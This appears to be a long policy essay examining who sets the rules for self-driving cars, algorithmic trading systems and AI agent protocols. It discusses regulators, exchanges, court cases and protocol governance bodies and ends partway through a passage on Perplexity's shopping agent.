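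Some authorities are developing their own versions of the "careful and competent driver" standard. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining this driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. Both methods use an existing standard for human drivers, which gives manufacturers less freedom to choose a definition that suits their own cars.

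China has gone furthest in spelling out the traffic rules. UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes how a road-safety institute under China's Ministry of Public Security turned them into 398 evaluation criteria covering 12 core driving tasks. The method holds automated driving systems to the same rules as human drivers, and testers apply the criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. China was already using the results in a pilot project for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

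The Chinese industry ministry is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements than the GTR, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They will cover Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Level 4 systems need no human fallback within the conditions they are designed for. The standards will therefore shift some of the interpretation of the traffic code from Chinese carmakers to state engineers.

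American carmakers also object to the wording. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the GTR as a whole and agreed that obeying traffic rules should be a design objective. But it argued that a duty to obey them could not work as a federal standard, because US law requires such standards to be objective and measurable, while state and local traffic laws often call for discretion. It made a similar complaint about the competent and careful driver, for whom the draft gives no baseline or method of proving equivalence. It also argued that regulating a different software version for every jurisdiction was impractical.

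The first two objections are sound under self-certification, because a maker that has to declare its own compliance needs a test it can run, and "drive as carefully as a careful person" is not such a test. The objection about software versions is weaker, because a car that crosses a state line has to follow the new state's rules whatever the federal standard requires. The Alliance itself wants makers' safety management systems to support collecting and integrating updated traffic rules.

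The Alliance proposed replacing the absolute duties with a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, along with measurable tests based on particular traffic scenarios. The tests would make the standard easier to check. Replacing the duty to obey traffic rules with a risk standard would also let a maker defend a breach by arguing that it was safe, and the maker would hold most of the evidence.

### A norm in a guidance note

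Governments and industry are still writing the guidance and interpretation document that will provide much of the practical meaning of the UN texts. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets passages of the regulations beside explanations and examples. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would add a statement to the introduction that the guidance neither limits nor adds to the requirements, and that its examples are not compulsory.

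A British proposal of 28 April 2026 shows how much explanatory guidance can settle. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft Regulation concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. A car joining a motorway from a slip road often makes another vehicle slow down, so a literal reader could count ordinary merging as disruption. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that Britain wanted to replace a phrase in the guidance about preventing normal interaction with one about allowing it, and to change "require other road users" to "may technically require other road users".

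With those changes, a self-driving car could join traffic from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if others had to adjust their speed. As with the two robots in a narrow corridor, somebody has to lose a little time. A strict reading of "disruption" would put nearly all of the delay on the self-driving car and its passengers, while the British reading shares it roughly as human drivers do now. The change affects who slows down for whom at every slip road, though few road users will ever hear of it.

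Other guidance details duties that the regulations only name. Draft text in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* lists orders that police and other road-safety agents might give a car, such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a certain road. The orders may come by siren, lights, sign or recorded message. The maker may have a remote employee deal with them, or let the officer drive the car.

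The guidance is likely to arrive after the Regulation it explains. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules discussion at WP.29 for November 2026 and possible adoption for March 2027, but the Regulation could take effect at the end of January. Some countries wanted the document finished sooner, while others warned that changing the schedule could jeopardise national consultations. For at least a few weeks, authorities may have to judge safety cases using only draft guidance.

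Work on the next version has begun. A working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs includes interactions with other road users and how to assess a car against the standard of a competent and careful driver.

### Britain's route

Britain is adding its own test on top of the UN Regulation. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as travelling "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". It gives no figure, so the minister decides what risk is acceptable, and may decide differently for different places and conditions.

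Some tolerance for infractions is hard to avoid. Over millions of miles, any car will eventually miss a speed sign behind a branch, and a standard of zero infractions would keep every self-driving car off the road. But the same Act lets the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent on the ground of a single infraction. If a fleet of 1,000 cars drove 100 miles per car each day and averaged one infraction per 100,000 miles, the minister would have a new ground for suspension every day. In practice, which rules matter will depend a good deal on which infractions the minister chooses to act on.

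The safety half of the test depends on a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, released for comment in June 2026.

| | What a self-driving vehicle should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code |
| 2 | Maintain control at all times |
| 3 | Predict, detect and respond to hazards |
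| 4 | Adapt to road and weather conditions |
| 5 | Behave predictably |
| 6 | Improve road safety for all |
| 7 | Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk |
| 8 | Interact safely with emergency services |
| 9 | Drive itself only within the limits of its design |
| 10 | Take account of the territory where it operates |

The first principle covers speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions. It has no written exception, so it is stricter in tone than the Act, which allows a low risk of infraction. It also goes beyond the law, because the Highway Code contains both legal duties, marked by the word "must", and advice that a human driver may ignore without automatically committing an offence.

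The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles but need not apply each one rigidly. The third principle, which calls for action appropriate to the context to avoid or minimise harm, may also allow some flexibility. But the draft does not rank the principles. If an ambulance comes up behind a self-driving car at a red light, the car should stay where it is under the first principle and respond safely to the emergency services under the eighth. A company has to program a response in advance, with little guidance from the draft.

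The department left out three other principles raised in an earlier call for evidence. It regarded the ability to drive without human monitoring as implicit in the other principles, and thought other parts of the regulatory system could deal better with cyber resilience and explainability. It also left out passengers' safety and wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigations and the sharing of lessons from incidents, again because other rules could cover them. Leaving out explainability matters most for understanding how a car reads the law, because a car can behave well in a test for reasons that would make it behave badly elsewhere.

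The department chose the same overall standard as the UN Regulation, that of a careful and competent driver. It considers such a driver better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed. Some critics thought it too low for machines that never tire. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or a way to measure one.

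The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, so a company could not collect enough miles before authorisation to prove that it met the target. Collision rates also vary by type of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. These are good reasons not to make a collision rate a condition of authorisation now. They apply less to the annual report that the minister must publish on the whole fleet, because the data will accumulate over time.

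The Department for Transport ran the consultation from 17 June to 9 September 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the minister can authorise any vehicle under the Act. Later revisions, however, take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. Members of Parliament will therefore vote on whether self-driving cars should obey the Highway Code, but not on how long a car should wait at a junction before edging forward.

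### What makers decide

Company engineers choose how large a gap a car needs before it turns across traffic, how early it slows for someone near a crossing, and how closely it follows the car ahead. Researchers have proposed a formula for this following distance. Engineers also choose whether the car keeps to the speed limit when everyone around it is going faster. These choices make up a driving style, and makers have sometimes let that style include breaking the law.

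The clearest case is Tesla's rolling stop. From late 2020, the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver has to supervise, could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report to NHTSA, the car could do this only if the driver had switched the function on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

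Tesla's engineers had in effect written a conditional exception to the stop-sign law and installed it in cars across the country. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states write stop-sign laws. It got the function removed because failing to stop raises the risk of a crash, which made the software a safety defect. The recall therefore weakens the Alliance's argument that federal regulation cannot incorporate state traffic law, since NHTSA dealt with a programmed breach of a rule that all states share without copying 50 traffic codes into a federal standard. This method works best for clear rules like this one, and it works after the software is already on the road.

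Tesla continued to offer a choice of driving styles, and in October 2025 it added a profile called "Mad Max", which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often than the "Hurry" profile does. Some drivers reported that cars using it exceeded posted speed limits. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information and that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driving software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

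When a car offers a menu of driving styles, the maker writes the options and the driver picks one, so each can blame the other when the car speeds. Holding the driver responsible makes some sense while a person is supervising. It doesn't work for a driverless car, because only the company that sets the style could have chosen differently. The British Act provides for this case by requiring a designated company to take general responsibility for each authorised vehicle's continued ability to drive safely and legally.

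Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that it had programmed its cars to drive more assertively to cope with busy streets in San Francisco. Its passengers do not choose a driving style, so the company chooses for them and for everyone else on the street.

### Obeying the law or driving like people

The first argument for human-like driving is that other road users expect a car to behave as cars usually do. A driver following a car that hesitates at every gap may run into it or overtake somewhere unsafe. One respondent to the British call for evidence warned that over-cautious cars could provoke aggressive driving by humans. The worry is plausible, but a single response is weak support for letting cars break rules. The UN Regulation's provision on unreasonable disruption is a better argument, because it makes excessive caution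 itself a regulatory problem.

Strict compliance with the law has different strengths. A pedestrian at a stop sign can rely on the rule without knowing which company built the approaching car or which profile its owner selected. A software update can also make tens of thousands of cars roll through stop signs overnight, whereas one impatient driver does so only on one route. A car moving at 5.6 miles an hour covers two and a half metres every second, which leaves little room if its cameras have missed a child.

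Much of what people call assertive driving is legal. A car may pull into a modest gap or edge forward at a busy junction, and there its maker has good reason to copy competent human drivers, subject to an authority's check of the safety case. The rolling stop was a different kind of decision because lawmakers had already required a full stop. If Tesla thought its conditions made rolling stops safe, it could have taken its evidence to state legislatures. Cyclists have done so with some success. Idaho has let them treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, and several other states have followed.

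Speed limits are a harder case. On a British motorway where most cars are doing 75 miles an hour, a self-driving car that keeps to the limit of 70 obeys the first draft principle but makes others overtake it. A car that keeps up with the traffic may be more predictable, but it breaks the law for the whole journey. If regulators conclude that a small margin is safer, they could write its size into the rules, much as the proposed annex to the COLREGs would for distances at sea.

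## Who writes the rules that trading algorithms meet on an exchange?

Exchanges write most of the rules that trading algorithms meet in the market, and the firms that run the algorithms write most of the rest. Legislators and regulators decide what kinds of limits must exist but seldom set the numerical values. An exchange can also reject a forbidden order before it trades, a power no traffic authority has over a self-driving car's manoeuvres.

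### One order's path

Suppose an algorithm at a European investment firm generates an order to buy 40,000 shares that trade at about €20 each, or about €800,000 in total. Buying them all at once would push up the price, so the algorithm splits this "parent order" into 40 "child orders" of 1,000 shares each.

An algorithm's orders first go through the firm's own checks. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, requires firms to control their algorithms, and the technical standard RTS 6 lists the controls. One is a price collar, which blocks orders priced too far from the market. If the market price is €20, a 5% collar blocks any bid above €21. Other controls cap an order's value, its number of shares, the number of messages the firm sends, and how often a strategy can repeat automatically.

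RTS 6 does not specify the figures. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets supervisor, each firm sets them at its own discretion, considering what it trades, where it trades, and how much risk it wants to take. ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to parent orders as well as child orders. If the firm in the example caps orders at €500,000, the parent order exceeds the limit even though each €20,000 child order is within it.

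The child orders then reach the trading venue. RTS 7, the companion standard for venues, requires the venue to apply its own price collars and size limits. MiFID II also requires venues to be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to completed trades. A firm that sends 1,000 orders and completes ten trades burdens the venue's computers and shows other traders prices that mostly disappear without a trade.

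Orders that pass these checks enter the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. Most stock exchanges use price-time priority, which means that the best-priced order trades first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. If two firms bid €20, the bid that arrived a microsecond sooner has priority. Some futures markets instead divide each trade among the waiting orders in proportion to their size. The first rule rewards speed and the second rewards large orders, so the choice affects what trading firms spend money on.

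Two further rules cover emergencies. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's waiting orders at once, and both the firm and the venue must have one. A circuit breaker pauses trading when a price moves too far.

| Rule | What EU law requires | Who fills in the details |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's price collar and size limits | RTS 6 requires them | Firm |
| Venue's price collar and size limits | RTS 7 requires them | Venue |
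| Order-to-trade limit | MiFID II requires the ability to impose one | Venue |
| Matching priority | Fixed rules, in no prescribed order | Venue |
| Circuit breaker | MiFID II requires the ability to halt trading | Venue |

### Two ways to make a rulebook

In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes exchanges "self-regulatory organizations", which write their own rules and file proposed changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC invites comments on significant changes and must approve or reject them within a statutory deadline. A rule must not be designed to permit "unfair discrimination" between customers, issuers, brokers or dealers, and it must not burden competition unnecessarily. Small changes can need approval too. For example, the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change To Modify IEX Rule* concerns one optional setting for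 one type of order.

In the EU, legislators adopted MiFID II, and the European Commission adopted RTS 6 and RTS 7 from drafts by ESMA. Firms and venues work out the details of the duties these rules impose, and national authorities supervise them. There is no EU-wide counterpart to the SEC's practice of publishing an exchange's proposed rule for comment.

The American system therefore gives rivals and investors a better chance to contest a venue's rule before it takes effect. It does much less to reveal trading firms' internal limits, which are mostly private in both the United States and Europe.

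### Rules written after crashes

Many of these controls followed accidents. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell until it was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described how a mutual fund company had set out to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders were rapidly trading contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster as the price fell.

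The fall in the futures stopped after a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. No similar pause covered individual shares across all exchanges. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their levels shortly before, some at a cent and some at $100,000. Exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator cancelled those trades. They chose the 60% threshold after the trades had taken place, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price had to bear the loss.

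Exchanges then wrote circuit breakers for single stocks. In 2012 the SEC approved their joint "limit up-limit down" plan, which keeps a share from trading outside a moving price band. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange.

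That rule did not prevent heavy losses at Knight Capital, a large American broker. According to the SEC's later enforcement order, Knight began installing new software on 27 July 2012 but missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server kept sending child orders without counting how many shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, and in 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of an algorithm's child orders, partly to catch loops of this kind.

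A trader's mistake at Citigroup in London set off a flash crash in Nordic shares on 2 May 2022. British regulators found that the trader had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the basket, and a trading algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. A pop-up had shown 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all.

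ESMA and national supervisors responded to the crash by jointly reviewing firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that practices often differed and were not always robust. The 2026 briefing separates "soft blocks", which warn a trader, from "hard blocks", which a trader must not be able to override. ESMA wants firms to code the hard limits into the algorithm where possible.

The CFTC considered writing more of the detail itself. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have set out controls and testing duties and required some trading firms to register. It would also have given officials access to algorithms' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly to handing over their code, and a revised version in 2016 did not end the dispute. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and instead adopted three principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and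 reduce disruptions from electronic trading, subject all electronic orders to pre-trade controls, and notify the CFTC promptly of significant disruptions.

The principles can outlast any particular technology, and exchanges know their own systems well. But the principles let exchanges choose the limits, and exchanges earn fees from the traders those limits restrain.

### The European briefing of February 2026

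ESMA's briefing is not binding, but ESMA encourages national authorities to use it in inspections and authorisations. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* (2026), calls the briefing's interpretation of algorithmic trading broad. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer automatically sets any parameter of an order other than where to send it, such as its price, size or timing, even if a person approves every order by hand. Using a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, unless an algorithm then executes the trade.

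Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies the existing duties to it. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, consider new tests after retraining a model, and watch for small recalibrations that add up to an untested material change. Some firms use AI only to generate signals for a conventional algorithm, and ESMA wants them to consider the signals' risks when setting pre-trade limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review.

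A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier is "fully and solely responsible" for compliance with MiFID II and RTS 6. It has to understand and control the algorithm, and its contract should let it stop trading without the supplier's consent. Supervisors therefore know which firm to hold to account. The rule does less to address the programmer's influence, since a supplier may sell the same logic to many firms, each responsible only for its own use.

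### The 350-microsecond delay

The fullest public argument over a trading norm concerns Investors Exchange, or IEX, which opened as a US stock exchange in 2016. Judge Walker (2022) describes how it works in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Incoming orders travel through a 38-mile coil of cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Price data from other exchanges bypasses the coil, so news of a price change elsewhere reaches IEX before orders from traders who have reacted to it.

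The delay is meant to counter "latency arbitrage". Suppose a pension fund offers shares on IEX at $10.00 just as the price on other exchanges rises to $10.01. A very fast trader can buy the shares before the fund updates its offer and resell them for a penny more each.

At first the delay protected only certain hidden orders whose prices IEX adjusted automatically. In December 2019 IEX asked the SEC to approve a new type, the D-Limit order, which traders could display publicly. According to the SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2020), a formula in IEX's rulebook, the "crumbling quote indicator", uses quotes on other exchanges to predict when the best national price is about to change. When the formula predicts a fall, IEX lowers a D-Limit bid to one cent below that price, and when it predicts a rise, IEX raises a D-Limit offer to one cent above it. The repriced order gets a new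 timestamp, so it goes behind earlier orders at its new price, and it doesn't return to the old price when the signal ends.

### Who gained and who lost

The SEC acknowledged that the D-Limit order helps traders who post prices and wait, and harms those who profit by reaching outdated prices first. The indicator was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007% of trading hours, but in that time IEX received 33.7% of its marketable orders (orders that can trade immediately) and executed 24% of its displayed volume.

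A group of 27 asset managers supported the proposal, as did Vanguard, T. Rowe Price and Goldman Sachs. Many supporters argued that fast traders' ability to trade against outdated prices discouraged investors from displaying orders. Two electronic trading firms, Virtu and XTX, suggested that the new order type could lead to more displayed orders or better prices.

The opponents included Citadel Securities, a high-frequency trading firm, and Nasdaq, a rival exchange. Citadel argued that traders using D-Limit could copy the best prices from other exchanges and rely on IEX to protect them when those prices moved. Nasdaq pointed to an IEX officer's statement that three firms accounted for 55% of the volume taken from displayed orders while the signal was on. It questioned whether IEX should penalise the traders behind the other 45% to deal with three firms.

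Citadel also reported that in May 2020, 15% of the orders it sent to IEX to fill retail customers' trades arrived while the signal was on. If those orders had arrived at random times, the share would have been far below 1%, so something linked them to the signal. Citadel suspected that its own purchases on other exchanges had turned on the signal before its order reached IEX. The SEC answered that brokers could time their orders to reach all exchanges together, and that in Citadel's example the IEX trade appeared to have come last. That answer is reasonable for a firm with Citadel's technology, but it puts the burden of adapting on the buyer.

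The SEC approved the order type in August 2020. It found the discrimination fair because the protection was narrow, automatic, and open to every trader on the same terms at no extra charge. Six months earlier it had rejected a plan from another exchange, Cboe EDGA, to delay only the orders that take existing prices, by up to four milliseconds, all day. Only fast traders could have used that time to change the prices they had posted. Cboe had also produced no comparable evidence of latency arbitrage on its exchange.

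Citadel sued, arguing that the burst of orders might reflect ordinary flurries of trading. Prices do tend to move when people trade heavily, so the 24% figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. IEX's data on who sent the orders is stronger evidence, because proprietary trading firms were more likely to trade while the signal was on, and brokers acting for clients were more likely to trade at other times. The court thought traders could hit such brief moments only through incredible chance or incredible technology.

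Citadel also argued that a deliberately delayed quote could not meet the legal requirement of "immediate" execution. Walker compared the delay to a child who is told to clean her room immediately and blinks once more than necessary before starting. On 29 July 2022 the court upheld the approval. The court reviewed whether the SEC had acted reasonably and explained itself, so it did not decide whether a different rule would have been better.

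### The delay moves to options

In January 2025 IEX proposed a similar system for options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a security at a set price. Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, explains why old prices are a bigger problem in options markets. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but around 1.5 million options. When one stock's price changes, a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, may have to update hundreds or thousands of option prices. Market makers post more than 99% of the orders and quotes waiting in options markets.

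The options version protects only market makers registered with IEX, whereas any trader can use a D-Limit order. IEX cancels or changes a market maker's outdated price only when it would hurt the market maker, and lets the trade go through when the price is in the market maker's favour. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* notes that the SEC acknowledged that the system directly benefits some market makers over other participants. The SEC approved it in September 2025 because it expected the market makers to offer better prices and larger quantities in return.

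Citadel sued again, and three competing options exchanges supported it. There was less evidence this time because IEX's options exchange had not opened and had no trading record. Five market makers had told the SEC that latency arbitrage was common and costly, and one reported spending at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses. Such firms know the problem well, but they stood to gain from the rule. Still, Citadel offered no evidence that latency arbitrage was absent from options markets, and on 29 May 2026 the court accepted the SEC's findings. The court noted that the law forbids only unfair discrimination.

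Traders can't always avoid an exchange whose rules they dislike. For stocks, SEC Rule 611 generally requires a venue to satisfy a better-priced "protected" quote elsewhere before trading at a worse price, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). IEX's quotes have that protection, so the delay it imposes on orders affects firms that never chose to trade there.

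That may change, because on 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the proposal would simplify the market and let competition shape it (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)*, 2026). An SEC official expected a decision in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, 2026). Options exchanges must honour one another's quotes under a separate plan, so repealing Rule 611 would not by itself free options traders from IEX's delay.

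### Learning to hold back

Some trading rules depend on what a trader intends. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's rulebook and US law both forbid it. Intent is hard to prove when a person designs the strategy, and harder when an algorithm learns one by trial and error.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied that problem in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulated market, a few informed traders learn what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. If the informed traders all trade heavily, the price quickly reveals what they know and their profits shrink. They would all earn more by holding back, but each could gain in the short run by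 trading more than the others.

The informed traders are reinforcement-learning programs. Each one estimates how much every possible action earns in a given situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. The programs don't communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate. They still learn to trade cautiously enough to earn more than they would under competition, and prices come to reflect less of their information.

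Dou and colleagues found two ways this outcome can arise. When there is little random trading, the programs can infer from the price that someone has traded too heavily. They learn to respond by trading heavily themselves, which makes the deviation unprofitable. When there is a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy for this punishment to work. A program that tries heavy trading and loses money may then abandon it permanently, even if it would have been profitable on average. All the programs make this error, so they all end up trading cautiously.

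The experiment differs greatly from a real exchange. Its programs use a simple learning method and train for very many rounds in a market whose basic conditions stay fixed. Real firms use different models, change them often, and face new competitors. A program that experimented more might also discover that heavy trading is profitable. The result therefore shows that collusion without agreement is possible, but it doesn't establish how common it is.

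The existing controls would be unlikely to catch this behaviour. Price collars and size limits block orders with extreme prices or sizes, while these programs profit by trading less. A spoofing rule would not apply, because their orders are meant to be filled, and a competition authority looking for an agreement would find none. ESMA's definition brings such programs under RTS 6, but the tests in RTS 6 apply to one firm's algorithms at a time, and this behaviour appears only when several firms' algorithms trade together.

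## Who writes the rules for software agents that deal with each other online?

Technology companies write most of the rules that software agents share online, mainly through protocols, which are published specifications of how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and pay. Protocols contain few rules about how honestly an agent must bargain, so its honesty depends on the model behind it and on the instructions of whoever deploys it. An exchange's rulebook binds every trader because all orders pass through the exchange's computers, but two shopping agents may deal with each other without an intermediary.

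### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most €120. The shop's own agent has instructions to accept any price of €95 or more.

The agents first have to find each other. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025, the shop's agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), other agents can read the card and delegate tasks without a person arranging the handover. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let the buyer's agent check cryptographically who issued a card, but not whether the shop will deliver on time.

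The shop's agent then has to check the shop's stock. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how an agent connects to databases and other tools. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify founded, covers the steps of shopping, including loyalty programmes and returns. For payment, the agents can use the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, UCP can use AP2 to record cryptographic evidence that the customer consented to the purchase. The shop could point to that evidence if the customer later disputed the charge.

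None of these protocols sets the price. Both sides would accept any price between €95 and €120, but a buyer's agent that reveals its limit in its first message will probably pay close to €120. The shop's agent might claim that only two grinders are left when the warehouse holds 200, and the buyer's agent might invent a cheaper offer elsewhere. A2A carries false messages like these because they have the same format as true ones. It also doesn't specify how many counter-offers an agent should make before giving up.

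Protocol writers could cover some of this. For example, they could require the shop to sign its stock figure, which would give the customer evidence if the figure was false. A payment authorisation capped at €120 would also prevent an overpayment, however persuasive the shop's agent was. But protocol writers can't anticipate every misleading sentence a language model might write, so many of the rules for bargaining will remain in the agents' instructions.

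### Who can change a protocol

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) now hosts both MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation, which houses open-source projects, set it up in December 2025 with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. MCP was among its first projects, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation has places for eight Platinum members, which pay dues of at least $350,000, and all eight are taken. Each has a guaranteed seat on the governing board, according to the foundation's *Members*, and sends one representative to the committee that reviews proposed new projects. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists Consumer Reports, which tests products for American shoppers, among the new Associate members, who have no vote.

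Changes to a protocol's text go through the project that maintains it, and the projects' charters distribute power quite differently.

| Protocol | Who votes | What a decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, December 2026 | Eight Core Maintainers, as individuals | A vote of the Core Maintainers | The two Lead Maintainers, who are among the eight |
| A2A, March 2026 | Eight companies, one vote each | A majority of those present, with at least four present | Half of those present |
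| UCP, April 2026 | Tech Council of 16 | A majority | Half of the members, or a separate Governing Council |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves no seats for companies, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat. Its Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, though the rules say they are expected to explain themselves publicly. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, and these changes need votes from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and approval from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. Delimarsky works at Anthropic, which invented the protocol, according to MCP's *Maintainer update* (2026), and Soria Parra helped create it there. The Agentic AI Foundation presents its neutral governance as protection against a single vendor's decisions. For MCP that protection is partial, because two people with ties to Anthropic can stop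 any change to the protocol.

A2A gives its seats to eight companies, which appoint employees and can replace them: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. If only four attend a meeting, three can pass a decision, but an electronic vote needs five. These rules predate the move to the new foundation and were meant to be temporary. Under them, a permanent arrangement is due 18 months after the project began, unless the committee chooses another date. The Linux Foundation announced the project on 23 June 2025 (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*), so the 18 months end on 23 December 2026.

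Google and Shopify, the founders of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), kept the most control. UCP's charter, *Governance*, gives them four Tech Council seats each and originally left four for everyone else. In April 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined Etsy, Target and Wayfair on the council (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). eCommerceNews Australia reports that the council expanded to 16 seats. If Google and Shopify still hold eight, they can block any proposal together but need one more vote to pass one.

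A three-seat Governing Council can veto the Tech Council's decisions and remove its members by simple majority. Google and Shopify have one vote each, and in the first year Google also casts the vote of the vacant third seat, so it can win any vote even if Shopify opposes it. The charter's stated reason for the proxy is to speed up early growth.

A firm that dislikes a decision about an open protocol can usually copy the protocol and change it. MCP's code and specification, for example, carry an open licence. But customers' agents may no longer be able to communicate with a shop that adopts its own version. Like a rule that robots keep right, a protocol is useful mostly because everyone uses the same one, so the people who control the main version have power even over firms that are legally free to leave.

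Payment companies also write their own rules. More than 60 organisations in payments and financial services support AP2, and Visa has published a Trusted Agent Protocol to help shops distinguish agents acting for real customers from malicious bots.

Older standards bodies work on the underlying layers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership. Its working group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" rather than counting votes, and participants can appeal. In 2025 the IETF set up a group on how automated programs can prove their identity to websites. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has paying members, but anyone may join its community groups, one of which discusses agent protocols. These groups can publish specifications but cannot make them W3C standards.

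The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers agent identity and security, among other subjects. NIST consults the public and then decides the text itself. Its guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and NIST cannot veto changes to MCP or A2A.

### Amazon's terms and Perplexity's agent

A shop may not want outside agents at all. A2A works only if the shop has published an agent to talk to. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, needs no such cooperation because its optional assistant shops on the ordinary Amazon website through the customer's own account. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant sends screenshots of the page in the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions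 on where to go next. The browser itself requests the pages from Amazon.

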